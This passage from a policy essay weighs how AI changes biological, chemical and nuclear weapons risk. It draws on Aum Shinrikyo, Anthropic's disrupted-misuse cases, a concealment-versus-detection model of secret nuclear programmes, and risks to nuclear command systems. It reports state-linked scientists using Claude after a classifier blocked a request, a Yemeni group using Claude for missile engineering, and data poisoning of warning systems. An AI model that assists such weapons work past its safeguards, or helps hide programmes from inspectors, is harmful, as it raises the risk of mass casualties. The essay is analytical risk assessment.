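The study's more detailed findings only partly support the idea that states gain most. In biology, they suggest that AI most helps state programmes designing new agents and "mid-level" actors, who are scientists without weapons knowledge. In chemistry, people with some training gain most. In the nuclear field, AI may help states new to weapons work more than established nuclear powers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also says that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

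Trained people working outside their own field are among those who gain most from AI help. They can use much of the help that a complete beginner cannot, and they need it, while a leading specialist does not. They might work for a government, a terrorist group or nobody at all, so a simple choice between novices and states leaves some of them out.

### When intent is what is missing

In the expected-harm formula, AI help adds nothing if nobody makes an attempt. Bajema and Zarka say risk analysts neglect intent, and they want each assessment to link a particular actor to a particular weapon and purpose. They also find that state interest in biological weapons has moved from battlefield use towards small, deniable operations. A government that wants to poison one exile, for example, has little use for a weapon that could start an epidemic.

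Often, a state lacks only the intent to build nuclear weapons. Japan, for example, has the engineers and the plutonium but has chosen not to build a bomb. Lack of intent protects against proliferation, but less dependably than a shortage of material, because a new government or a frightening war can change a country's intentions much faster than the country can build an enrichment plant. Outsiders may not notice the change until work has begun.

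It is usually hard to tell whether a terrorist group lacks intent or ability. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, is valuable evidence because its intent is clear.

### What Aum Shinrikyo had, and what it achieved

The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts Aum Shinrikyo's assets at more than $1 billion and its membership at 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide. The cult recruited scientists specifically to develop weapons. After it failed badly in Japan's 1990 election, its leader, Shoko Asahara, shifted from preparing his followers to survive an apocalypse to trying to cause one.

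*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes, partly from interviews with former leaders. Bleek draws on this work in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* to explain the biological failures. Seiichi Endo, who headed the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but he had little of the practical experience with bacteria that the cult's two main biological projects required.

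In 1990 the cult sprayed large amounts of a liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin near Japan's parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it made 450 tonnes of the liquid. Nobody fell ill, not even a member who had slipped into a tank of it. The cult turned to anthrax in 1992, but the strain it used was harmless. Asahara concluded that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

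The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, trying to kill judges hearing a case against it. Eight people died, one of them years later, and hundreds were hurt. The subway attack nine months later killed 14. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said the difference was that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

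The cult also wanted nuclear weapons. Police seized documents from Kiyohide Hayakawa, who led its efforts to buy arms in Russia, that contained the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and several prices. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not tell whether he had discussed this with a seller. They confirmed that an employee of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, belonged to the cult, but found no proof that this person had helped it. In 1993 the cult bought a 500,000-acre sheep farm in Western Australia, in an area with a known uranium deposit, and members told a geologist they wanted to export the ore.

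Ore would have been of little use to the cult without an enrichment plant. Its $1 billion would have paid for the cheapest open nuclear programme, by OTA's estimates, but not for a larger secret one. A cult could hardly have built an enrichment plant in the open.

### Which failures AI advice might have changed

Jonas Sandbrink, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), thinks AI might have helped Endo in his work on anthrax. Endo had access to relevant written instructions but failed to make a harmless strain dangerous. An AI assistant could have adapted the instructions to his situation and helped him find his mistakes.

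Sandbrink distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. AI can do little to improve physical skill, such as handling laboratory tools. It may help more by supplying undocumented tricks that someone could put into words, or knowledge normally spread among specialists in different fields. Endo, a virologist working with bacteria, probably needed those tricks and that specialist knowledge more than physical skill.

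Bleek thinks that even with a better strain, the cult would have struggled to grow it, avoid infecting its own members and spread it effectively. Suppose the cult had a 1 in 10 chance at each of these three steps and at obtaining the strain, and AI advice had raised each chance to 1 in 2. Its overall chance of success would have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 16, which is 625 times as high. An adviser who gives partial help with every step can therefore matter much more than one who solves a single problem, even if the attacker still usually fails.

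Advice would have helped least with the cult's poor judgement. Its members sprayed the botulinum liquid even though mice in their own tests had shown no ill effects. Later in 1990 they dismantled their weapons facilities because they mistook arrests over a land purchase for the start of a police raid. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame the cult's nuclear and chemical setbacks on fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership. Members also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. An AI system could have told Asahara that these ideas were hopeless, but the scientists he already had could have told him the same thing.

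Aum Shinrikyo made sarin and killed people with it without AI, though AI might have improved the sarin. AI advice could not have supplied the fissile material the cult lacked for a nuclear weapon.

Bergen (2026), a writer on terrorism, uses Aum's record to argue that American officials after 2001 should have been more sceptical that al-Qaeda could carry out a large attack with such weapons. The argument is weaker for a group with today's AI, which could get some of the expertise that Aum had to recruit. Such a group would still need money, a place to work and leaders who listened to advice. Aum was a wealthy organisation, not a group of novices, and its chief biologist was working outside his own field, much like the mid-level actors in Bajema and Zarka's findings.

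### The people Anthropic caught

Recent cases of AI misuse show more directly who seeks its help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its sections address seven kinds of harm, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but none covers nuclear misuse.

The company describes five biological cases but withholds the names of the countries and institutions.

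| Who was involved | Subject of the work | Help they got from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists planning work at a military research institute | Changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it more harmful | None with the grant application, which a classifier blocked; later, editing of research documents |
| A researcher with credible institutional backing | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and writing, from older and weaker models |
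| An applicant for research at a state-linked disease laboratory | How the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| A state-supported researcher | Animal venoms, with new medicines as the stated aim | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigned toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | Computational design and help with progress reports |

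All of these people were working scientists. At least four of the five cases had a link to a state, and none involved a known terrorist. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it judged the help in the bird flu case to be mainly clerical. It also examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

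Experts disagreed about what the cases meant. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). He noted that the viruses are existing public health threats and that the American military also studies dangerous diseases to protect its troops. The scientists may have broken the company's access rules to hide a weapons programme, or to get the best tools for their careers.

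Koblentz's reading fits the evidence better, since Anthropic could not establish what the research was for. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* says there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The biological cases don't fully support that claim, because they show risky research and forbidden access but not an intention to hurt anyone.

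The purpose of the conventional weapons work was much clearer. Anthropic describes six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles, including a hypersonic version. It used Claude in place of human software engineers, with separate copies of the model writing code, doing research and checking the results. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

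Volz reports that the context clearly points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The Houthis are a non-state actor by the usual definition, but they govern territory and already have missiles, so they resemble a state programme far more than the lone attacker of the novice model. Anthropic found that the actors in all four weapons-design cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in it.

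In one of the Russian cases, someone claiming to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, compare prices and write tender documents. The goods included magnetic sensors, solar cells for spacecraft and oxygen equipment for aircrews, and the likely customers were the Russian government and defence industry. Anthropic could not confirm the final customer for some of the orders, and it does not show that the sensors or solar cells ever arrived.

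The same report supports the novice model in one field, cyberattacks. Anthropic found that individuals and a state espionage operator had each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. A cyberattack can succeed using only computers, but a missile or biological weapon has to be physically made, which gives an advantage to states and state-like groups that already have staff and equipment.

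### What the detections can show about nuclear interest

The absence of a nuclear case from a company's report is strong evidence against nuclear misuse only if the company would probably have found and published one. Suppose that, before reading the report, someone thought there was a 20% chance that a nuclear weapons programme had used Claude during those months. If Anthropic had a 90% chance of catching and publishing such a case, its absence lowers the estimate to about 2%. If Anthropic had a 30% chance, the estimate falls only to about 15%.

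The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Anthropic published only selected examples of the most notable and novel activity, and it might give a nuclear finding to the US government without publishing it. It found the Russian procurement work especially hard to identify because each request looked ordinary, as would many purchases for a nuclear programme.

Nuclear scientists also have good reason to avoid an American company's servers. One Chinese defence researcher in the report used Claude to build software for attacking air defences, but was also running a separate AI model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not monitor it.

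The number of biological cases is also a poor guide to relative interest. Far more scientists work on viruses and toxins than on uranium enrichment, and Anthropic has built some of its strictest filters for biology, so it is more likely to notice biological work. The report also has no separate section on chemical weapons, but that doesn't mean nobody wants them.

The detections show that engineers and buyers working for armed forces already use commercial AI, even when the company forbids it. People in a nuclear programme could use the same kind of help with software, paperwork and suppliers, but one company's records cannot show whether they already do.

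## The case that AI-enabled nuclear proliferation is underrated

Some nonproliferation specialists think the usual ranking of AI risks takes too little account of governments using AI in secret nuclear programmes, which they will try to keep untraceable. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that people tend to worry either about human extinction or about a "bomb in a cave", in which a terrorist group or technically weak state uses AI to bypass the obstacles to a weapon. They accept that material, manufacturing and testing are still serious obstacles, but expect most of the risk to lie between these extremes, for example where AI helps a technically advanced state through the last difficult stages of making a weapon.

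Most of the case therefore concerns governments. Only the arguments about freely available models, cyber theft and skewed attention apply to terrorists as well.

### A race between concealment and detection

The most detailed argument is that AI may improve states' ability to hide a nuclear programme faster than it improves others' ability to find one. Allison and Herzog modelled this race mathematically in 2025. In their model, companies constantly improve the technologies that help a state build a weapon unnoticed, including language models, 3D printing and computer simulation, because ordinary customers pay for them. The satellites, sensors and software that help governments and the IAEA detect a programme improve in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis.

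Allison and Herzog give each side a score and call the difference the Relative Advantage Index (RAI):

RAI = concealment score − detection score

Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30. The scores have no units and simply express the common view that detection is well ahead today. The concealment score then follows an S-shaped curve:

concealment score = 120 ÷ (1 + 5 × e^(−g × years))

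Here g sets the speed of progress. The score levels off at 120 because even perfect advice cannot remove the physical limits on producing material. The detection score rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 points in year 7.

The index determines how likely others are to detect a secret attempt to build a weapon:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

If the detection score is 10 points higher than the concealment score, the chance of discovery is about 98%. It falls to 55% when the scores are equal and to 12% when concealment leads by 10 points, and it never drops below 10%. Allison and Herzog also assume that about ten advanced states without nuclear weapons each have a 0.5% chance of trying to get them in any year, which works out to one attempt every 20 years on average.

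They ran the model over ten years at three speeds of AI progress. In the "Limited" scenario, concealment technology at first doubles about every three years, roughly the pace at which 3D printing spread (g = 0.23). In the "Disruptive" scenario it doubles every 25 months, the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models (g = 0.33). In the "Transformative" scenario it doubles every seven months, as some measures of AI ability had recently done (g = 1.19).

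Allison and Herzog then added two variations. A detection "moonshot" replaces the usual upgrades with gains of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and makes each point of lead count for more. Under "opportunism", up to four times the usual number of states make an attempt once concealment is far ahead. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within the ten years.

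| AI progress | Usual detection upgrades | Moonshot | Opportunism | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early spending on detection could contain the risk if AI progress is moderate, but that very fast progress would overwhelm detection efforts. Governments would then do better to control the technology itself or to give states fewer reasons to want a nuclear weapon.

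### How far the results follow from the assumptions

The first column of the table takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The detection formula works almost like a switch: hardly any attempt escapes while detection is ahead, and about 90% escape once concealment has a clear lead. So, to a good approximation:

expected undetected attempts = 0.05 × 0.9 × years in which concealment leads

In the Limited scenario, concealment takes the lead after 6.3 years and keeps it for the remaining 3.7, which gives an expected 0.17 undetected attempts. In the Disruptive scenario, it leads for 5.6 years, which gives about 0.25, and in the Transformative scenario, it leads for 8.9 years, which gives 0.40. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−expected number), or 16%, 22% and 33% respectively. These are almost exactly the published figures.

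The assumptions tightly limit the answer. Without opportunism, the expected number could never exceed 0.05 × 0.9 × 10, or 0.45, even if concealment took the lead on the first day. With opportunism, the limit is four times as high, at 1.8, so the assumed number of attempts matters as much as anything the model includes about AI.

The moonshot results also depend on the chosen numbers. The three upgrades bring detection to 82 points, while concealment can reach 120, so concealment is bound to end up ahead if AI progress is very fast. If concealment were capped at 80, detection would move back ahead in year 6 however fast AI improved. The near-zero risk in the Limited scenario comes partly from ending the scenario at ten years. Under the same formulas, concealment would overtake detection about four months later unless detection improved again.

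Some of the model's assumptions understate the danger. At the starting index of −30, a secret programme has only about a 1 in 180,000 chance of escaping detection, yet Iraq and Syria each hid one for years. The danger is overstated elsewhere, because the model counts an undetected attempt as a success, although the state might still fail to build a weapon. The model also keeps detection upgrades the same size in all three scenarios, so detection gains nothing from faster AI progress.

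The growth rates have the least evidence behind them. The Limited scenario already looks out of date because it assumes AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and current models are well past that in mathematics and programming. But doubling a model's performance on some measure every seven months does not double a state's ability to hide an enrichment plant, and nobody has measured how much that ability improves as models do.

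Allison and Herzog acknowledge much of this. They present the index as a way to organise thinking, not to predict the future, and say their opportunism figures rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". But they write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk under Transformative AI, when by their own formula it would cut the risk by only about 6%. This mistake affects their advice, because they recommend raising this minimum as one of the two most useful things governments could do.

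The best reply to the argument as a whole is that people trying to detect proliferation can use AI too. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) describes a tool that two American national laboratories are developing to alert IAEA inspectors to anomalies at plants that reprocess nuclear fuel. Pan and Cheng also expect language models to help customs officers recognise controlled goods and exporters investigate their customers. If such tools improved as steadily as commercial AI, the detection score would rise continuously instead of in a few steps, and concealment might never overtake detection.

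Allison and Herzog doubt that public agencies can adopt new tools that fast. Software also can't analyse data from a site that inspectors aren't allowed to enter, as in Iran. The model is therefore weak evidence for any particular level of risk, but it supports the narrower claim that a detection upgrade prevents the most proliferation when it arrives before concealment outpaces detection. Governments that wait for the next scandal before funding an upgrade may be too late.

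This race matters little for terrorism, because a group that steals its fissile material has no enrichment plant to hide.

### States that are already close to a weapon

Some states have high nuclear latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly if they decide to. The ten or so advanced states in Allison and Herzog's estimate know how to produce fissile material but may lack people who know how to turn it into a weapon. Allison and Herzog think that, in the worst case, AI systems could rival a team of weapon designers within a few years. They cite Kaplow and Musto, among others, for the idea that AI may replace the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and to hide it.

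No company would have to set out to build such a system. A specialised tool for nuclear weapons would have few customers, but developers have strong commercial reasons to make general models good at mathematics, programming and science. With access to such models, a state that once considered a bomb too difficult to build might decide it was feasible.

Even a modest saving of time could matter, because other governments need time to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state with enough material needs 24 months to design and build a weapon, that half of this is knowledge work, and that other governments need six months to notice and a year to agree on a response. If AI makes the knowledge work ten times faster, the state needs only 13.2 months. The other governments would then act almost five months after the weapon was finished, instead of six months before.

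AI could also help a state keep a nuclear weapons programme secret by reducing the number of specialists it needs. Defectors and spies have exposed several secret programmes, and a smaller staff means fewer people who might talk. If each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the secret in any year, a programme with 1,000 insiders has less than a 1% chance of staying secret for five years, while one with 200 has a 37% chance. AI would reduce staff much less in a programme that still has to build an enrichment plant, because it cannot replace most of the people who construct and run the plant.

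These changes might affect a state's strategy as well as its speed. The political scientist Vipin Narang, whose work Allison and Herzog use, distinguishes states that hedge, hide or sprint. A hedging state develops its capability within a lawful civilian programme and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A hiding state works in secret, and a sprinting state races openly for the bomb. If AI shortened the final stage, hedging would become more attractive, because a state could stay within the law for longer and still arm itself soon after deciding to. That might even delay proliferation, since a government that can build a weapon at short notice has less need to build one now, though this may not reassure its neighbours.

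Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, doubts that AI will speed up nuclear programmes much. According to Allison and Herzog, he argues that states may struggle to fit new technologies into a nuclear programme, as they have in the past because of complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states already have people who can use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. The comparison is loose, because drone pilots can practise every day and replace lost drones cheaply, while weapon designers working in secret have scarce data and can rarely test anything important.

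A more basic objection is that the states closest to being able to build a weapon mostly have plenty of specialists and hold back by political choice. States without specialists mostly lack fissile material too. AI therefore removes the last obstacle only for the few states that have the material but not enough people to turn it into a weapon. The argument is strong for those states, and Iran may be one of them, since Israel killed several of its nuclear scientists in June 2025.

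Terrorists would have access to some of the same help. Pan and Cheng point out that anyone can now run capable open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, on local computers, where no developer can detect misuse or enforce a refusal. They call such a model "the perfect assistant" for a group seeking weapons of mass destruction. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, warns that the limits on commercial models will not last forever, and that the spread of models may become a bigger problem than the misuse of existing ones. But terrorists would still need uranium for a nuclear weapon, which a model cannot supply, so open models add more to the danger of chemical and biological attacks than to that of nuclear ones.

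### Smaller plants and fewer purchases

AI could weaken the material barrier if it made fissile material easier to produce in secret. Allison and Herzog are concerned about AI combined with 3D printing and computer-controlled machine tools. A state that can make its own precision parts does not have to order them from the few suppliers that governments watch, and it may need fewer conspicuous buildings. Bajema and Zarka think such methods may also leave less detectable waste.

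New enrichment methods might have a larger effect. Centrifuges have already made plants smaller, and nonproliferation specialists have long worried that laser enrichment could shrink them further. AI might speed up research on such methods, as it speeds up other engineering.

Allison and Herzog also raise the more distant possibility that AI could help existing nuclear powers develop a "pure-fusion" warhead. Today's thermonuclear weapons use a fission explosion to set off fusion, but a pure-fusion weapon would not need one. Such a weapon would completely undermine the usual argument about materials, because inspectors look for uranium and plutonium and its maker might need neither. No country is known to have built one, so the research is worth following but is hardly a reason to change the ranking today.

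The evidence for the nearer possibilities is also thin. The specialists in Bajema and Zarka's survey expected only incremental gains from 3D printing and robotics. A state that makes its own components still needs advanced machines and high-grade materials, and exporters already need a licence to sell many of these. Engineers have worked on laser enrichment since the 1970s, but it has not yet replaced the centrifuge.

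If plants did become smaller, satellite monitoring would lose more of its value than inspections would. Inspectors could still detect uranium particles that escape from a small plant, but only if they knew which building to visit and were allowed inside. The danger would therefore grow in countries that keep inspectors out, since those that give them broad access would remain fairly easy to check.

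Even a much smaller plant would be beyond nearly any terrorist group, so this argument concerns states.

### Stolen secrets

Publicly available AI models have little to learn from because weapon designs are secret, but theft could change that. Bajema and Zarka point out that if nuclear-armed states digitise their design information and bring AI into their weapons systems, hackers will have more to steal, and AI will make the hacking easier. A government that obtained such data could use it to adapt its own model, which would remove one of the main limits on how much AI can help a new nuclear state.

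AI can already discover and exploit unknown security flaws, which led Anthropic to restrict access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) opens its case for new rules with that decision.

Specialists who think mainly about existing arsenals may overlook this danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research, who considered AI in nuclear weapons research less risky than AI that advises leaders in a crisis. That ranking makes sense for the risk of accidental war, but it could well be reversed for proliferation, because research systems hold the data that a would-be nuclear state most wants.

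Defenders have several advantages, however. Governments keep their most sensitive weapons data on networks not connected to the internet, so a hacker usually needs an insider's help. AI also strengthens cyber defence. Pan and Cheng report that the IAEA hopes machine learning will help nuclear operators notice unusual activity on their networks, though suitable data are scarce and the software's conclusions can be hard to explain.

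A thief who stole a bomb design would still lack fissile material. Stolen plans for the plant that makes the material could be more useful. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from his work in the Netherlands, and they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Pakistan still needed years of construction and a worldwide buying effort to use them. This suggests that theft can give a determined state a much better start but does not remove the slow physical work that others can detect.

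A terrorist group with no nuclear material has little use for a hacked weapon design, but hacked information about a nuclear site could help it steal the material. It would still have to get past the guards. Bajema and Zarka think AI could improve a non-state group's reconnaissance, including its search for weaknesses in physical security. Shaw and colleagues worry that groups could find and exploit weaknesses in civilian nuclear facilities. Sabotage of a power station could be very serious, but it would not give anyone a nuclear weapon, so its risk should be estimated separately.

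### Attention follows what researchers can test

Biological risk may look larger than nuclear risk partly because researchers can study it openly, while seriously testing whether AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon involves secret information. Each published result in biology leads to more questions, funding and headlines. The lack of published nuclear results can be mistaken for evidence that the danger is small.

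Bajema and Zarka warn about this kind of imbalance too, though they blame it on writers' neglect of intent. They ask whether governments can be sure they are dividing limited resources well. They also warn that nuclear experts, whose field changes slowly, may become complacent about a technology that changes fast.

Nuclear specialists who study AI mostly study topics other than proliferation. Allison and Herzog found that much of the scholarship concerns command systems and escalation, with relatively little systematic work on whether language models could help a state build a bomb. Participants in the February 2026 meeting sorted AI's uses in nuclear systems into eight kinds, all relevant to countries that already have arsenals. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) criticizes researchers and policymakers for fixating on AI launching nuclear weapons.

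AI safety researchers concentrate on biology and nuclear researchers on war between existing powers, so neither group focuses on the emergence of new nuclear states. No international body covers this risk either. Pan and Cheng note that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models that non-state actors might use, even if a model could aid proliferation.

One objection is that biology gets more attention because a small group could start an epidemic, which would be true even if it were easy to test how much AI models help with nuclear weapons. The shortage of such tests also makes the estimate of nuclear risk more uncertain, but not higher, because the missing results might be reassuring.

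Bajema and Zarka's warning is limited, because they see little effect on nuclear weapons programmes and are mostly concerned with AI in command systems. Bajema's earlier paper, *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (2024), described the reality as "more nuanced" than media attention to chatbots suggests. Allison and Herzog count that paper among the optimistic ones.

The people arguing for more attention are also not fully independent of one another. Herzog, Shaw, Potter, Pan and Bajema all have posts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, which also helped found the Vienna centre that published Bajema and Zarka's study. They disagree on important points, and their shared employer doesn't make them wrong, but their articles shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations.

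The argument about attention is still a persuasive reason to find out more. It applies to terrorists as well as states, since researchers have published almost nothing on whether AI would help a terrorist group obtain a nuclear device. The gap in attention is wider for states, because AI companies' weapons thresholds mainly concern individuals and small groups.

### Whether one new nuclear state leads to others

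If one country builds nuclear weapons, its rivals may decide to build them too, so an estimate that counts only the first country may be too low. Suppose each new nuclear state prompts an average of r others to follow. The total is then 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r) if r is below 1. That gives 1.25 new nuclear states if r is 0.2 and two if r is 0.5. AI help that led one government to build a bomb could therefore have about twice its apparent effect.

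Fear alone might be enough to start such a chain. If AI made secret programmes harder to detect, inspectors could no longer reassure a government that its rival was keeping its promises, even if the rival had no programme at all. Allison and Herzog mention this fear as one reason for adding opportunism to their model. They suggest that two or three more states might secretly seek a weapon once AI had lowered the barriers and detection had fallen behind. Their formula for the number of attempts is:

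attempts a year = 0.05 × (1 + 3 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40))))

When concealment leads by 40 points, this gives 0.125 attempts a year, two and a half times the normal rate. The rate approaches 0.2 as the lead grows. Over ten years of Transformative AI, the expected number of undetected attempts rises by about one, from 0.40 to 1.44.

That result does not show a cascade, however, because states in the formula respond to the gap between concealment and detection, not to each other. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that real decisions are not independent, and they leave alliances and rivalries to future research. The size of the increase comes directly from the 3 in the formula, a value they chose because it seemed plausible.

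The historical evidence for the idea is mixed. Pakistan sought the bomb largely because of India, and the Soviet Union because of the United States. But people have often predicted cascades that never happened. Twenty years after North Korea's first nuclear test, neither South Korea nor Japan has built a weapon, although both could. American protection is a large part of the reason, along with the political and economic damage they would suffer. In recent decades r has probably been well below 0.5, and it depends more on whether countries trust their allies than on AI.

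Those conditions can change, and a cascade could move faster if AI had already shortened the time each country needed to build a weapon. Cascades usually slow because a second country takes years to follow the first, which gives diplomats time to offer security guarantees or threaten sanctions. If several latent states could each build a weapon within months, each would have reason to fear being the last to start.

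Terrorists do not take part in such a chain, but every new nuclear programme creates another stock of fissile material they could try to steal.

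## Nuclear war through AI in military systems, compared with proliferation

Many specialists think AI's main nuclear danger comes from its use by the nine states that already have nuclear weapons, rather than from helping another country build them. AI could change these states' nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders of an attack, help them decide what to do, and transmit their orders.

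According to European Leadership Network (2025), the five nuclear states recognised by the NPT are considering AI for functions that could directly or indirectly affect nuclear decisions, because they want to modernise ageing equipment and keep up with rivals. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* adds that even AI outside the command system, used for intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, can influence how leaders see a threat. The concern is mostly about the information and advice leaders receive before deciding on a launch, since hardly anyone expects a government to leave that decision to a machine.

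### Errors in warning and advice

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so a leader who wants to respond before it lands has only minutes to decide. AI could assess satellite and radar data faster than current systems, but it would have to detect a kind of attack that has never happened. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that training data is scarce, so a system that works well in simulations may struggle in real use.

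Nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every alarm will be false, even with a very good warning system. Safety therefore depends on people doubting the alarm. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm.

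Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, could weaken that doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system gives one false alarm a year and leaders would launch on one false alarm in 10,000. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 10,000. If AI cut false alarms to one every ten years, but leaders trusted the new system enough to launch on one in 100, the yearly chance would rise to 1 in 1,000. A more accurate system can therefore make war more likely if people's trust in it grows faster than its accuracy.

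AI that advises on a response raises similar problems. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may get a computer-generated menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. AI is also dangerous if it shortens the time for a decision, because leaders then have less time to call the other side or wait for better information. A panellist at the February meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists argued that slow, human communication between rivals can calm a crisis.

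### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Several nuclear states protect this ability by hiding missiles on submarines or moving them on trucks. AI that combined satellite images, radio signals and sonar might find enough of these weapons for an enemy to consider destroying them all in a first strike.

If an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher:

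chance of destroying them all = (chance of destroying each one)^(number of launchers)

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

Tracking could improve for years with little effect on a large nuclear force, then quickly become dangerous. A small force is vulnerable much sooner, and a new nuclear state would probably start with one.

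Even a 37% chance of destroying every launcher leaves a 63% chance that at least one survives and destroys a city. Few leaders would accept those odds, but the other side cannot be sure its opponent would refuse them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a state afraid of losing its hidden weapons may feel compelled to use them first. Such a state might also keep them on higher alert or let junior commanders launch them, which would make an accidental war more likely.

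Submarines are probably safer than mobile launchers on land because seawater blocks light and most radio waves, and AI cannot find a signal that no sensor has picked up. Defenders can also use decoys and move their weapons more often. Countries may therefore fear a disarming strike well before anyone can carry one out.

AI-guided conventional weapons could also hit nuclear sites during an ordinary war. Arms Control Today says India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Such an attack risks nuclear retaliation whether or not AI helped choose the target.

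### Cyberattacks, false information and fear of a rival's lead

Hackers could break into NC3 networks or corrupt ("poison") the data used to train an AI system. Mennesson and Harjani warn that data poisoning could make a system ignore certain threats, and that this might go unnoticed until a crisis. Isolated networks are harder to attack, but the Federation of American Scientists reports proposals to include commercial systems in future American NC3, which could give hackers more ways in.

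A cyberattack could cause a war without sending a false launch order. If a government finds an intruder in its warning network during a crisis, it may not be able to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable the network before an attack. Leaders who expect to lose their communications have a reason to act before that happens.

False information can have a similar effect. In December 2016 a website published an invented Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan, and Pakistan's defence minister responded by publicly reminding Israel that his country had nuclear weapons too. Israel said the report was false, and the dispute did not escalate. AI can now produce far more convincing fakes, such as a video of a president announcing a strike. Governments can check such claims against their own intelligence and call each other, so a fake would probably be most dangerous if it appeared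 alongside real signs of an attack. Unlike the other pathways, this one is open to a small group with no nuclear material and little money.

Governments may also fear that a rival's lead in AI will eventually end deterrence. A country that expected a rival to become able to find its submarines, disable its command system and shoot down its remaining missiles might think its weapons would protect it for only a few more years. It could respond by building more weapons, sabotaging the rival's data centres or, in the worst case, going to war before then.

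This fear could grow even if the lead did not exist. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda notes that other countries may not immediately know when someone has made a major AI breakthrough. He recalls that well after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, President Truman still seemed to doubt that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Governments could just as easily overestimate a rival. Still, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb, although some Americans urged this, and the Soviet Union did not start a war over American missile defence plans in the 1980s. An arms race is therefore more likely than a preventive war.

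### How language models behave in simulated crises

Language models could influence nuclear decisions by summarising intelligence or drafting options for military staff. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested how eight models from American and Chinese companies answer questions about nuclear policy. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, drawing on research into past crises. The team then varied which country was making the decision and some of the wording, producing 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses in total.

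| Decision | Scenarios | What the models chose | Prompts on which all five answers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
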